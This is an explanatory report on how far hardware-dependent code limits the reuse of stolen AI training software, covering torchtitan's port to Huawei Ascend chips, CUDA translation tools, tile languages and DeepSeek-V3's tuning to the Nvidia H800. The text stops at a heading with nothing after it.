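# How Far Hardware-Specific Code Limits the Reuse of Stolen AI Training Software

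## What is in a training codebase, and which parts depend on the hardware?

Training software is the code an AI developer uses to turn a very large body of text and other data into a working model. The leading laboratories keep theirs secret because it contains much of what they have learned about training models well. Large training runs use thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. These chips differ from maker to maker. Nvidia sells GPUs, Google designs TPUs, Amazon has Trainium and Huawei has Ascend. A program tuned for one of them may run slowly on another, or not at all. If someone stole the code of a laboratory that trains on Nvidia GPUs but had only Ascend chips to run it on, the code's usefulness to them would vary from part to part, because a training codebase is a stack of layers and some of them depend very little on the hardware.

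### What a training run does

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of large matrices, whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters in repeated steps. In each step, the software takes a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. A loss function measures how wrong the predictions were. The software then works backwards through the operations to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust every parameter slightly to lower the loss. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's state, so that training can resume from that point after a crash.

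This is fairly simple on one chip but difficult at scale. *TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens and took 30.84 million GPU-hours on about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 80 days with every chip running constantly. No single chip can hold such a model, so the chips have to split it between them and exchange results many times within every training step.

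### The layers, from the model down to the machine room

Torchtitan, the PyTorch training codebase that Liang and colleagues describe, is a useful example because it is open source. Its developers deliberately separate the definition of the model, the helper code that splits the model among chips, and the loop that runs the training steps.

The model definition lists the parts of the network and how they connect. The training recipe consists of the settings that make a run succeed: architecture, data mixture, learning rates, number formats and schedules. Most of this needs no particular chip when written as mathematics. Torchtitan's definition of Llama 3.1, for example, contains no code for splitting the model across chips. The main setting that depends on the hardware is the number format, which is how the software stores each number. The usual format takes 16 bits. Float8 takes 8 and saves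 time and memory, but only on chips with arithmetic units for it, such as the H100. Batch sizes also depend on the hardware, since a batch has to fit in a chip's memory.

The layer below the model is the framework, usually PyTorch or Google's JAX, which lets a programmer write "multiply these two matrices" in Python without spelling out how. By default, PyTorch runs one operation at a time, using a ready-made routine for the chip. JAX normally passes whole functions to a compiler, XLA, which produces code for TPUs, GPUs or other chips. Most of a framework's source code is common to all chips, but users install a version built for particular ones. The installation guide in PyTorch's *torchtitan* lists separate downloads for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and ROCm, AMD's equivalent. User code can also name a specific chip. A line of Python that ends in `.cuda()` sends data to an Nvidia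 GPU, and it fails on an Ascend server unless other software intercepts the call.

The parallelism plan sets out how to split a model, its data and its computation among accelerators. Torchtitan offers four methods, which users can combine. With fully sharded data parallelism, each chip works on different text and stores a slice of the parameters, fetching the rest from other chips as needed. Tensor parallelism splits single matrix multiplications into pieces. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on successive groups of chips, and context parallelism divides long texts. To train Llama 3.1 405B on 512 H100s, Liang and colleagues sharded four ways, split tensors eight ways and built a pipeline of sixteen stages (4 × 8 × 16 = 512). They split tensors eight ways because each of their servers held eight GPUs. Tensor parallelism makes chips wait for one another inside every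 layer, so it is usually worthwhile only over the fast links within a server. The same methods would make sense on almost any cluster, but these numbers are specific to this one.

To exchange data, the code calls a library for collective communication, which means operations that involve many accelerators, such as summing gradients. Nvidia's library is NCCL and Huawei's is HCCL. The layers above request an ordinary sum in the same way whichever library performs it. Code is harder to move to other hardware when programmers bypass the standard calls to gain speed. For example, Torchtitan has an asynchronous form of tensor parallelism that sends one chunk of a result while the chip computes the next, using memory buffers that the GPUs in a server can read directly from each other. This made training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 12.59% faster on 256 GPUs, but it helps only on H100s or newer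 chips connected by Nvidia's NVSwitch.

Below this layer are kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Chip makers supply libraries of kernels, and laboratories write their own where the libraries are too slow. MindStudio's *fused operator api replacement example*, a page for Ascend developers, replaces the standard PyTorch optimizer with a "fused" Ascend version, which combines several operations in one kernel to reduce trips to memory. It also replaces a standard pair of calls that reorders and reshapes a block of data with a single call that exists only for Ascend. Tile languages such as Triton reduce this dependence on the hardware by letting a programmer write a kernel in terms of blocks of data and compile it for more than one chip. However, Triton-Ascend's *Triton Operator Development Guide* explains that the programmer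 still has to divide the work differently, because an Ascend chip has dozens of cores where a GPU may have hundreds of processors.

Compilers and drivers turn all of this into instructions the chip executes. PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, records the model's operations as a graph, merges those it can, and writes fused kernels in Triton, which other compilers translate into machine code. The recording and merging are general, but the machine code runs only on the kind of chip it was compiled for.

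Liang and colleagues measured how much two hardware-dependent features, the compiler and Float8, speed up training. On eight H100s, the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained at 6,258 tokens per second per chip with neither feature, 6,674 with the compiler, and 9,409 with both. The plain version therefore ran at about two thirds of the tuned speed. This comparison probably understates how much speed depends on hardware-specific code, because the plain version already relied on good Nvidia kernels and eight chips put little strain on a network.

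Training code also relies on cluster services, which include the scheduler that assigns machines to jobs, the storage for data and checkpoints, and the monitors that detect failed chips. Torchtitan comes with a launch script for Slurm, a widely used public scheduler, and supports Flight Recorder, a tool that logs every exchange between chips so that engineers can find where a job hung. Large laboratories often use their own in-house services instead. Code that calls those services depends more on the laboratory's data centre than on its chips, but it may be just as hard for a thief to reuse as chip-specific code.

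### Measuring how well code fits a chip

The usual measure of how well training code fits its hardware is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that is used for the model's own computation. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication.

MFU = model operations per step ÷ (step time × number of chips × peak rate per chip)

By a common rule of thumb, training needs 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to compute the gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a step that covers 131,072 tokens therefore needs 6 × 8 billion × 131,072, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations. Eight chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could do 2 × 8 × 10¹⁵ = 16 × 10¹⁵ operations in 2 seconds. If they take 2 seconds to finish the step, the MFU is 6.3 ÷ 16, or 39%.

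If the same code runs on eight chips with a peak of 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the step takes 6 seconds, the chips could have done 6 × 8 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 19.2 × 10¹⁵ operations in that time, which gives an MFU of 33%. The run takes three times as long, mostly because the chips are slower, since the code fits the second chip nearly as well as the first. MFU is useful for judging a port (software changed so that it runs, and runs well, on other hardware) because it distinguishes poor adaptation from slow chips.

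Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) has limits as a measure, and they show up even in torchtitan's own figures. Liang and colleagues report an MFU of 33% to 42% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but their H100s were a non-standard version whose exact peak rate they did not know. They give no MFU for runs with Float8 switched on, because part of the work then runs on 8-bit units and part on 16-bit units. The two have different peak rates, and there is no agreement on which to use in the formula.

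### Torchtitan on Ascend

Huawei's engineers have moved torchtitan to Ascend, the company's chip programme, more than once. An early Ascend adapter was little more than a single file, which the user loads by adding one line at the top of torchtitan's training script. It sets some environment variables and replaces three things: the routine that looks up a chip's peak rate (the last term in the MFU formula), the profiling code, and RMSNorm, a common operation that rescales the numbers passing between layers. The Llama model definition and its configuration files stay where they are, with a few settings changed. The patch can be this small because other software does most of the adaptation. The user must first install Ascend's driver and firmware; CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA; and *TorchNPU*, the adapter through which PyTorch drives Ascend chips.

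CANN's *torchtitan-npu*, which Huawei's developers made public in April 2026, is a fuller extension. It replaces selected modules with Ascend versions after the code has defined the model and before it has split the model among chips, without editing torchtitan's own files. An August 2026 change to the extension by 张伟 (Zhang Wei), *Use bundled AscendC backend for torch.compile*, shows that the compiler keeps PyTorch's front end and uses Huawei's code only for the last stage, which writes the kernels.

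| Part | Torchtitan on Nvidia GPUs | Torchtitan on Ascend with the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Training loop | Torchtitan's own | The same, with patches |
| Model definition | Torchtitan's own | Chosen modules swapped; separate definitions for some DeepSeek models |
| Parallelism methods | Four, freely combined | The same four, plus custom forms of context parallelism |
| Framework | PyTorch built for CUDA | PyTorch built for ordinary processors, plus TorchNPU |
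| Communication library | NCCL | HCCL |
| Compiler | PyTorch front end, kernels in Triton | PyTorch front end, kernels in AscendC |
| Platform and driver | CUDA and Nvidia's driver | CANN and Ascend's driver |

The code in the upper rows changes little and the code in the lower rows changes almost completely, roughly as expected from the description of the layers. Even the upper rows required some work. When the developers fitted DeepSeek-V3.2 to a new version of torchtitan's configuration system, they had to fix faults in tensor, pipeline and context parallelism. One fault made the logged gradient size too large by a factor of about the number of tokens. The developers compare loss curves to catch such errors, in one case against a run on GPUs.

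Code that runs on a chip may still need more memory than is available. With torchtitan's default setup, Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open model, runs out of memory on a server with eight Ascend chips. Ascend therefore advises testing with fewer layers first and supplies a patch that computes the loss in chunks. `torch.compile` did not yet work in this setup.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 64 Ascend chips, CANN reports an MFU of 27.67%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the test forced an equal load on all of them. Real training does not guarantee that balance, so its MFU would probably be lower. The Llama runs on H100s also used a different model, so the gap between the two results is weak evidence of how much performance is lost by moving to Ascend.

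A private codebase full of hand-written kernels would be harder to move than Torchtitan, which was designed to be extended and was adapted by Huawei's own staff. But TorchNPU and CANN already exist, and a thief with PyTorch code and Ascend chips could start from them.

### Transferability and three degrees of reuse

Someone stealing training software would be after what the research organisation RAND calls "algorithmic insights". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or ease of deployment of AI systems. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation, but excludes trained models, raw datasets and public general knowledge. A single insight can exist in several forms at once. For example, a training recipe may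 be in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories.

One property they use to describe an insight is transferability, or how easily it ports across model families, hardware architectures, tasks or modalities (such as text and images). They treat transferability as part of the insight's value to an adversary, separate from how hard the insight is to protect, and they expect highly transferable insights to pose a greater risk of spreading.

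RAND's examples differ in how much they depend on the hardware. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of a gradient so that one bad batch does not ruin a training run, takes a line or two in any framework. FlashAttention is a kernel that computes a central operation of language models with fewer memory reads and writes. The idea is easy to explain and could help on many chips, but the kernel has to be rewritten for each. Because RAND's definition covers both idea and implementation, a single judgment about "the insight" would hide this difference. For stolen code, it is useful to distinguish three degrees of reuse.

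- Code that runs unchanged. Torchtitan's learning-rate schedule is an example, provided that the new chips have a working framework beneath it.
- Code that runs after porting. Most kernels belong here, as do the numbers in a parallelism plan. The thief pays in engineering time, and the result may be slower than the original.
- Code that can only be read. A script that calls a service inside the victim's data centre will not run anywhere else, and neither will a routine for a hardware feature that the new chip lacks. An engineer can still learn from it what the laboratory did, though a recipe is of use only to someone with the compute, data and staff to carry it out.

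One repository can contain all three kinds of code, and the same file can change from one kind to another when the chip changes. Torchtitan's code for MXFP8, another 8-bit format, runs unmodified on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. CANN's extension provides a version for the Ascend 950. The operation that version depends on is missing on the older Ascend 910B, and the extension's own test for it skips that chip.

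## Why does a program written for an Nvidia GPU not run on another chip?

A chip can execute only its own machine instructions, and Nvidia, Google and Huawei have each designed different ones. Programmers usually write kernels for Nvidia GPUs in CUDA's version of C++. Nvidia's compiler turns this source code into PTX, a low-level instruction language common to the company's GPUs, and then into machine code for a particular generation. Huawei's Ascend chips can execute neither PTX nor Nvidia's machine code. Many CUDA programs also call Nvidia's libraries, such as cuDNN for neural networks, which work only on Nvidia's hardware. McMahon explains in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* that developers who leave CUDA usually have to rewrite large parts of their code. Substitutes for the libraries, where they exist, are less mature.

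Adapters such as TorchNPU remove much of the difficulty of moving ordinary PyTorch code to another chip, so the remaining difficulty is mostly with kernels that a laboratory wrote itself. Compiling these kernels for another chip would replace the instructions but keep the way the program divides its work, which is based on how a GPU operates.

### One matrix multiplication on three chips

Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Every number in the result is a sum of 1,024 products. All three kinds of chip keep A and B in a main memory that is slow compared with the arithmetic units, so they compute the result in rectangular blocks, called tiles. For each tile, the chip copies a piece of A and a piece of B into small, fast memory, multiplies them, adds the products to running sums, and moves on to the next pieces. The chips differ in whether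 the hardware, the compiler or the programmer organises the copying.

An Nvidia H100 has 132 processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The program launches thousands of threads, which all run the same code on different data, and groups them into thread blocks. The hardware sends each thread block to an SM with room for it, and the thread block computes one tile. Its threads first copy the pieces of A and B into the SM's shared memory, which they can all read. *Tuning CUDA Applications for Hopper GPU Architecture* gives the capacity of this memory as 228 KB per SM. Tensor cores, circuits built to multiply small matrices, then do the arithmetic and keep the running sums in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. Once the tensor cores have processed the last pieces, the threads write the tile to main memory.

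Copying from main memory is slow, but the GPU does other work during most of the wait, without help from the programmer. A streaming multiprocessor (SM) holds up to 64 groups of 32 threads and switches to another group whenever one is waiting for data, according to *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of an online textbook on training large models.

A TPU has hardly any threads to switch between. *How to Think About TPUs*, the textbook's chapter on Google's chips, describes how a TPU does the same multiplication. The TPU copies pieces of both matrices into its on-chip vector memory and from there into a systolic array, a grid of 128 × 128 cells. Each cell holds one number from the second matrix. Numbers from the first matrix move through the grid, and each cell multiplies the number passing through by its own, adds the sum from the cell above, and passes the total to the cell below. The array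 can multiply an 8 × 128 piece by a 128 × 128 piece every eight clock cycles if the next pieces arrive on time. For code written in JAX, the XLA compiler plans these copies before the program runs.

On an Ascend 910, much of the planning falls to whoever writes the kernel. Separate units carry out the four steps that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs*, using buffers whose sizes come from *AMLA* (2025):

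1. A transfer engine copies pieces of A and B from main memory into a 512 KB buffer called L1.
2. A second engine moves a smaller piece of A into the buffer L0A and one of B into L0B, which hold 64 KB each.
3. The cube unit, Ascend's counterpart to a tensor core, multiplies them and adds the products to the running sums in L0C, which holds 128 KB.
4. A unit called FixPipe converts the sums to the output format and writes them to main memory.

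These units work at the same time, so the kernel has to signal when one step finishes and wait for that signal before starting a step that depends on it. Without the wait, the cube unit could start multiplying before its data had arrived. A programmer could avoid this by running the steps one after another, but then the cube unit would stand idle during every copy.

The Ascend 910B3 multiplies matrices on cube cores and does other arithmetic on separate vector cores. A result can pass from a cube core to a vector core only through main memory, and *AscendFHE* (2026) notes that the software must synchronise the two kinds of core itself. On a GPU, threads in one thread block can use both kinds of arithmetic unit on the same SM. This difference affects attention, the central operation of language models, because it alternates matrix multiplications with other steps. A GPU kernel such as FlashAttention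 keeps its intermediate results on the SM, and a line-by-line translation for this Ascend chip would have no equivalent place to store them.

Even chips from the same maker differ between generations. Early Ascend chips had a direct path from the cube unit to the vector unit, which newer ones lack, according to *NeutronSparse* (2026). Nvidia changed its tensor-core instructions between the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell. On Hopper, 128 threads issue such an instruction together, while on Blackwell a single thread issues it, according to an analysis of Blackwell's design by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Someone who stole Hopper kernels and had only Blackwell GPUs would therefore also have to rewrite some of the code.

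### Why the best tile size differs

The 1,024 × 1,024 multiplication shows how much depends on tile size. Large tiles save traffic to main memory, because the chip uses each number it fetches more often. For 16-bit inputs, Zhou and colleagues calculate the traffic as

bytes read = 2 × M × N × K × (1/m + 1/n)

where M and N are the height and width of the result, K is the number of products in each sum, and m and n are the height and width of a tile. The formula assumes that nothing fetched for one tile stays on the chip for the next. Large tiles have two drawbacks: there are fewer of them to share among the processors, and their running sums, at 4 bytes each, take up more of the fast memory. The table applies this to an H100, to the 16-core Ascend chip that Zhou and colleagues use as their example, and to a TPU with a 128 × 128 array.

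| Tile | H100 (132 SMs) | Ascend (16 cores, 128 KB for running sums) | TPU (128 × 128 array) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 256 tiles, work for every SM | Sums fit; reads 67 MB | Fills a quarter of the array |
| 128 × 256 | 32 tiles, 100 SMs idle | Sums fill the 128 KB exactly; reads 25 MB | Fills the array |
| 256 × 256 | 16 tiles, 116 SMs idle; sums would fill every register | Sums need 256 KB and overflow | Fills the array |

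The tile that suits the Ascend chip best leaves three quarters of the H100 idle. The smallest tile keeps the H100 busy, but it makes the Ascend chip read more than twice as much data as necessary and wastes most of the TPU. That tile would fill only a sixteenth of the 256 × 256 array on the newer TPU v6e.

On Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, the largest tile can be the best choice. *TileBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed two versions of a large 32-bit matrix multiplication on that chip. The version with 256 × 256 tiles was 1.55 times as fast as the one with 128 × 128 tiles and fetched about half as much data. On Ascend, the same tile forces the chip to keep moving unfinished sums out to main memory. Zhou and colleagues accept this extra data movement for some very large matrices, where bigger tiles cut reading by a third, but it has to be a deliberate choice.

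### Failing outright and running slowly

Huawei's guide *Migrating Triton Operators from GPUs* explains how to move kernels written in Triton to its Ascend chips. Triton is a tile language with compilers for both Nvidia and Ascend chips, so the language itself doesn't prevent the move. In the easiest case, a kernel that adds two lists of numbers, the kernel itself stays the same. The engineer imports Huawei's PyTorch adapter, changes `cuda` to `npu` wherever the surrounding Python code names the device, and deletes a check that makes sense only on a GPU.

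Other kernels stop with an error. One of the guide's examples fills an array of 1,073,741,824 numbers with zeros, in tiles of 2,048, which makes 524,288 tiles. That is normal on a GPU, where programmers often launch far more tiles than the chip has processors, but Ascend accepts at most 65,535. Increasing the tile size to 32,768 numbers reduces the count to 32,768 tiles and fixes the error.

In the guide's next example, the same repair causes a second failure. This kernel overwrites selected entries of an array, so it needs both the data and a mask marking which entries to change. Tiles of 32,768 numbers again keep the count within the limit, but the data and the mask then take 128 KB each in 32-bit form, and a vector core has only about 192 KB of working memory. Huawei's solution restructures the kernel without changing its arithmetic, keeping the large tile but processing it in a loop,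 1,024 numbers at a time.

Slow code is harder to notice, because it gives correct answers and no error message. The guide describes a kernel that reads down a column of a table with 1,024 rows and 32 columns, so each number it needs is 32 places after the previous one. The fix is to describe the table to the compiler as two-dimensional and read whole rows. Data should also start at multiples of 32 bytes for vector work, and of 512 bytes where a kernel combines cube and vector units. If the compiler finds no vector instruction for an operation, it generates code that handles the numbers one at a time. To discover this, the engineer has to compare the compiler's intermediate output with the kernel line by line.

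Zhou and colleagues measured how much such details can affect speed. They started with a matrix multiplication from Huawei's library that took 3,246 microseconds on an Ascend 910B. Better tile sizes reduced this to 3,055 microseconds. Rearranging one matrix in memory so that its rows started at multiples of 512 bytes reduced it to 1,789, and fetching the next piece during the current multiplication reduced it to 1,102. A final adjustment brought it to 1,091, about a third of the original time, for the same arithmetic on the same chip. Across about 80,000 matrix shapes, their kernels were on average 1.85 times as fast as the library's. The shapes came from recommendation systems and many are long and thin, so the difference is probably smaller for the large, regular matrices in most language-model training. Several of the researchers work at Huawei, and a thief might not have engineers who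 know the chip as well.

A ported program can also run but give wrong results. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes moving two jobs, both inference rather than training, from CUDA to a server with 16 Ascend chips. The move took twelve patches to Huawei's model-serving software, and Yu calls it "far from a recompile". One fault silently corrupted the model's output, but only when the model was split into pipeline stages, a case that the software's usual setup had never exercised. After the repairs, the port matched the reference scores on two benchmarks.

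### How often code failed to move in 2023

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to count both kinds of failure. They tested PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow (an older Google framework), all advertised as working on several kinds of chip. From each they took the 20 most used functions and a random sample of the rest, five from each tenth of the list ranked by use. After exclusions, 63 to 65 functions per framework remained. They ran each framework's own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a TPU v3, and measured how long the functions took.

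| Framework | Failed at least partly on the GPU | Failed at least partly on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

The most common cause of failure was that nobody had written the necessary kernel. Number formats caused over 30% of PyTorch's failures. Even among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46% failed on the TPU.

The PyTorch functions that did run on the TPU were often very slow. Of the 43 that the researchers could time on both chips, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU than on the GPU. Sorting slowed the most, from 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU to 948 on the TPU, while a common image-processing operation took only about 1.5 times as long. In JAX, however, 56 of 61 functions ran faster on the TPU. Google built JAX around the XLA compiler, whereas TPU support for PyTorch came later, in a separate library. Since the chip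 was the same, the difference suggests that the slowness came mainly from PyTorch's TPU software.

These figures overstate the slowdown for a long training run. Each test was short, so setup steps such as compiling a function or moving data to the chip took up much of the measured time, and a training run performs many of those steps only once. Mince and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

The tests also used old software, PyTorch 1.12, which came out before `torch.compile`, and they did not include Ascend. A recent comparison by SemiAnalysis found that TPUs served a language model at the same speed per user as Nvidia's B200 for about 19% less money, although their raw performance was lower across most of the range. That would hardly be possible if the main operations of language models still ran ten times slower on a TPU. The comparison provides little evidence about rarely used functions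 or code that nobody has tuned for the TPU.

### Translating CUDA code

Several tools are meant to reduce this rewriting. AMD's HIP is a version of C++ whose functions closely mirror CUDA's, so a converter can translate much of a program by renaming them. For example, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the chip, becomes `hipMalloc`. Renaming is not enough if a kernel contains PTX instructions or relies on threads running in groups of 32 (AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64). SCALE, a compiler from Spectral Compute, translates CUDA source code directly into programs for AMD GPUs.

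ZLUDA doesn't need a program's source code. It replaces Nvidia's software while a compiled CUDA program runs, and translates the program's PTX for a different GPU. Intel and AMD have both contributed to it, according to Overclock3D's *Nvidia bans the use of translation layers on CUDA software*.

Tools that translate CUDA code for AMD GPUs work as well as they do because an AMD GPU is built much like an Nvidia one, with many threads and a shared memory for each group of them. A translator for Ascend would also have to choose new tile sizes, assign work to the cube and vector cores, and add the copies and waits that are missing from CUDA source code because the hardware handles them. Stolen CUDA kernels would therefore be more useful to a rival with GPU-like chips, which some Chinese companies make, than to one with only Ascend 910s.

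Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA 13.3, restricts some of this translation. It bars users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling what its development tools produce "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". That output includes PTX and machine code, so the clause is directly relevant to ZLUDA's approach. A separate clause forbids reverse engineering the tools themselves, and another licenses the tools for developing applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs".

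The clause on output is narrower than the ban on translation layers that press reports described. It does not mention source code, and it does not stop a company from rewriting its own CUDA kernels in HIP or compiling them with a compiler that contains none of Nvidia's software. The clause is not new. Tom's Hardware traced it to the licence files installed with CUDA 11.6 and later, and thought ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers were the likely targets.

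The licence would probably not deter a thief, who has already committed a more serious offence. It may still hinder the thief, because it discourages law-abiding companies from building and maintaining translation tools that the thief could download.

### Tile languages

When a kernel is written in a tile language, the compiler manages the threads, buffers and copies. The kernel therefore contains fewer of the decisions that tie CUDA code to a GPU, but its speed depends heavily on how well the compiler handles these details.

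Cui and colleagues measured how well this works on Nvidia's own hardware. They wrote 45 operations in both Triton and cuTile, Nvidia's tile language, and ran them on a B200. After automatic tuning of tile sizes and similar settings, the Triton versions averaged 2.02 times the speed of standard PyTorch, and the cuTile versions averaged 1.58 times. They compared each kernel with its roofline, the highest speed that the chip's arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth allow. Only 7 of the 45 Triton kernels and 5 of the cuTile kernels reached 80% of that speed. Tuning had improved speed by only about a fifth, so most of the remaining gap had other causes, largely the code that the compilers generated. In an operation that writes data to listed positions, cuTile's compiler generated 17 times as many instructions as Triton's, mostly to guard against negative numbers that could never occur.

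TileBench used only one model of GPU, so it does not test whether code written in a tile language stays fast on a different chip. Zhou and colleagues offer limited evidence for Ascend. They left Triton out of their comparison because its kernels took far longer than those in Huawei's library, which they attribute to the overhead of automatic tuning and a compiler poorly adapted to Ascend's memory. They give no figures, and the compiler may improve. A stolen Triton kernel would still be easier to get running on Ascend than DeepGEMM, the matrix library of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. DeepGEMM targets Hopper GPUs, and Zhou and colleagues judge that it offers no portability to Ascend.

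## How closely was DeepSeek's training code fitted to the Nvidia H800?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes in detail how DeepSeek, the laboratory that wrote DeepGEMM, fitted its training software to one type of chip, the Nvidia H800. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. The company reports that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 GPUs, and that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this cost $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research and test runs.

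### A fast chip with slow connections

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for sale to China. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia reduced the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects GPUs in the same server, from 900 to 400 GB per second (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). It also slowed the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for language models.

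DeepSeek put eight H800s in each server. To make up for the slower NVLink, it gave every GPU its own 400-gigabit network card for InfiniBand, the network between servers. NVLink on the H800 carries 200 GB per second in each direction, or about 160 in practice. A network card carries 50 GB per second in each direction, or about 40 in practice. Traffic within a server is therefore about four times as fast as traffic between servers. With H100s and the same network cards, it would nominally be nine times as fast.

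These speeds shaped how DeepSeek divided training across its GPUs. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because the reduced NVLink speed made it inefficient, whereas Meta's Llama run on 512 H100s split tensors eight ways within each server. DeepSeek instead used a pipeline of 16 stages, spread the experts of each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and added data parallelism. Without tensor parallelism, each GPU has to hold more of the model. DeepSeek saved memory in other ways, such as by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them.

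### A limit on how many servers a token may visit

V3 has 61 layers, 58 of which contain experts. In each of those 58, a small routing function picks 8 of 256 experts for every token, and a ninth expert processes all tokens. Each GPU holds four of the 256 experts and each server holds 32, so the chosen eight are usually on other servers. Each of these layers therefore needs two exchanges: a dispatch, which sends tokens to their experts, and a combine, which brings the results back.

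If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, its GPU would have to send it over InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek limits each token to four servers. For each server, the router adds up the token's two highest scores among the experts there. It keeps the four servers with the highest totals and chooses the eight experts from those.

Each of the four servers receives only one copy of the token over InfiniBand, even when several of the server's experts will process it. The GPU that receives the copy forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold those experts. Because NVLink is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand (160 ÷ 50), forwarding a token to an average of 3.2 experts per server takes no longer than the InfiniBand transfer. DeepSeek calculates that V3 could use up to 13 experts per token (4 × 3.2, rounded up) without increasing communication time.

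The cap affects the model as well as the traffic, since a token may not be sent to an expert that the router would otherwise have chosen. A property of the H800 cluster therefore became part of the model's architecture. The code for the cap is ordinary arithmetic and would run on any accelerator, but a cap of four might not suit a cluster with a different balance of speeds.

### Twenty processors that only move data

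Like the H100, the H800 has 132 SMs, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, about 15%, for communication during training. Their tensor cores stand idle while the SMs do the following work:

- They pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink, and combine traffic meant for several GPUs in one server.
- They copy data between the network's buffers and the model's.
- They add up the experts' results.
- They rearrange data in memory and convert it between number formats.

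DeepSeek divided the 20 SMs into ten channels. Within each channel, different groups of 32 threads handle InfiniBand sending, forwarding from InfiniBand to NVLink, and NVLink receiving. The software adjusts the number of groups on each task as the load changes. In the combine step, the same tasks run in the opposite direction.

The other 112 SMs are computing at the same time, and all 132 share a cache. To keep the communication from interfering with the computation, DeepSeek used customised PTX instructions and automatically tuned the size of the chunks in which data travels. Both measures reduce how much of the cache the communication uses.

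DeepSeek later published its communication kernels as a library, *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The first version uses an undocumented form of an Nvidia load instruction. Under Nvidia's rules, the instruction's behaviour is undefined in this use, but in DeepSeek's tests it gave correct results on Hopper chips and made the program faster. A build option turns such instructions off for chips on which they fail.

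In both of its papers, DeepSeek asks chip makers to build separate hardware for moving data, to free the SMs for computing. On a chip with such hardware, much of V3's communication code would be unnecessary.

### DualPipe

In V3, communication between servers takes about as long as computation. A GPU that did one after the other would spend about half its time waiting. DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe to run the two at the same time.

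A pipeline splits a batch into micro-batches, which go forward through the stages and then backward. DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another. It cuts each pass into four parts: attention, dispatch, the experts' computation and combine. It arranges the parts so that computation for one micro-batch overlaps with communication for the other. DeepSeek adjusted by hand how many SMs work on computation and how many on communication.

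Pipelines also waste time in "bubbles", periods when a stage has nothing to do because its next micro-batch has not arrived. DualPipe shortens them by feeding micro-batches in from both ends of the pipeline. Each GPU then has to hold two copies of its share of the parameters, which costs little memory here because the experts are spread over so many GPUs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the size of the bubbles for DualPipe and two older schedules, called 1F1B and ZB1P:

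1F1B: (p − 1) × (F + B)

ZB1P: (p − 1) × (F + B − 2W)

DualPipe: (p/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

Here p is the number of stages, F the time for a forward pass through one stage, and B the time for a full backward pass. W is the part of B that computes gradients for the parameters, and FB is the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap. If p = 16, F = 1, B = 2 and W = 1, the bubbles are 45 units for 1F1B and 15 for ZB1P. If overlapping saved no time, FB would be 3 and DualPipe's bubbles would be 14, hardly better than ZB1P's. If overlapping reduced FB to 2, they would fall to 7. Most of DualPipe's advantage over ZB1P in this example depends on the hardware's ability to compute and communicate at once.

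Zhao and colleagues measured a training step of 19.93 seconds on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, including 2.06 seconds of pipeline bubbles, when GPUs sat idle waiting for work. They report a model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak computing rate used for training, of 43.7%, or 38.9% excluding the half of the attention calculation that the model does not need. Both figures somewhat overstate how fully the chips were used, because they are based on the H800's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic, while V3 did most of its matrix multiplications in 8 bits, for which the peak rate is higher.

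### Did DeepSeek bypass CUDA?

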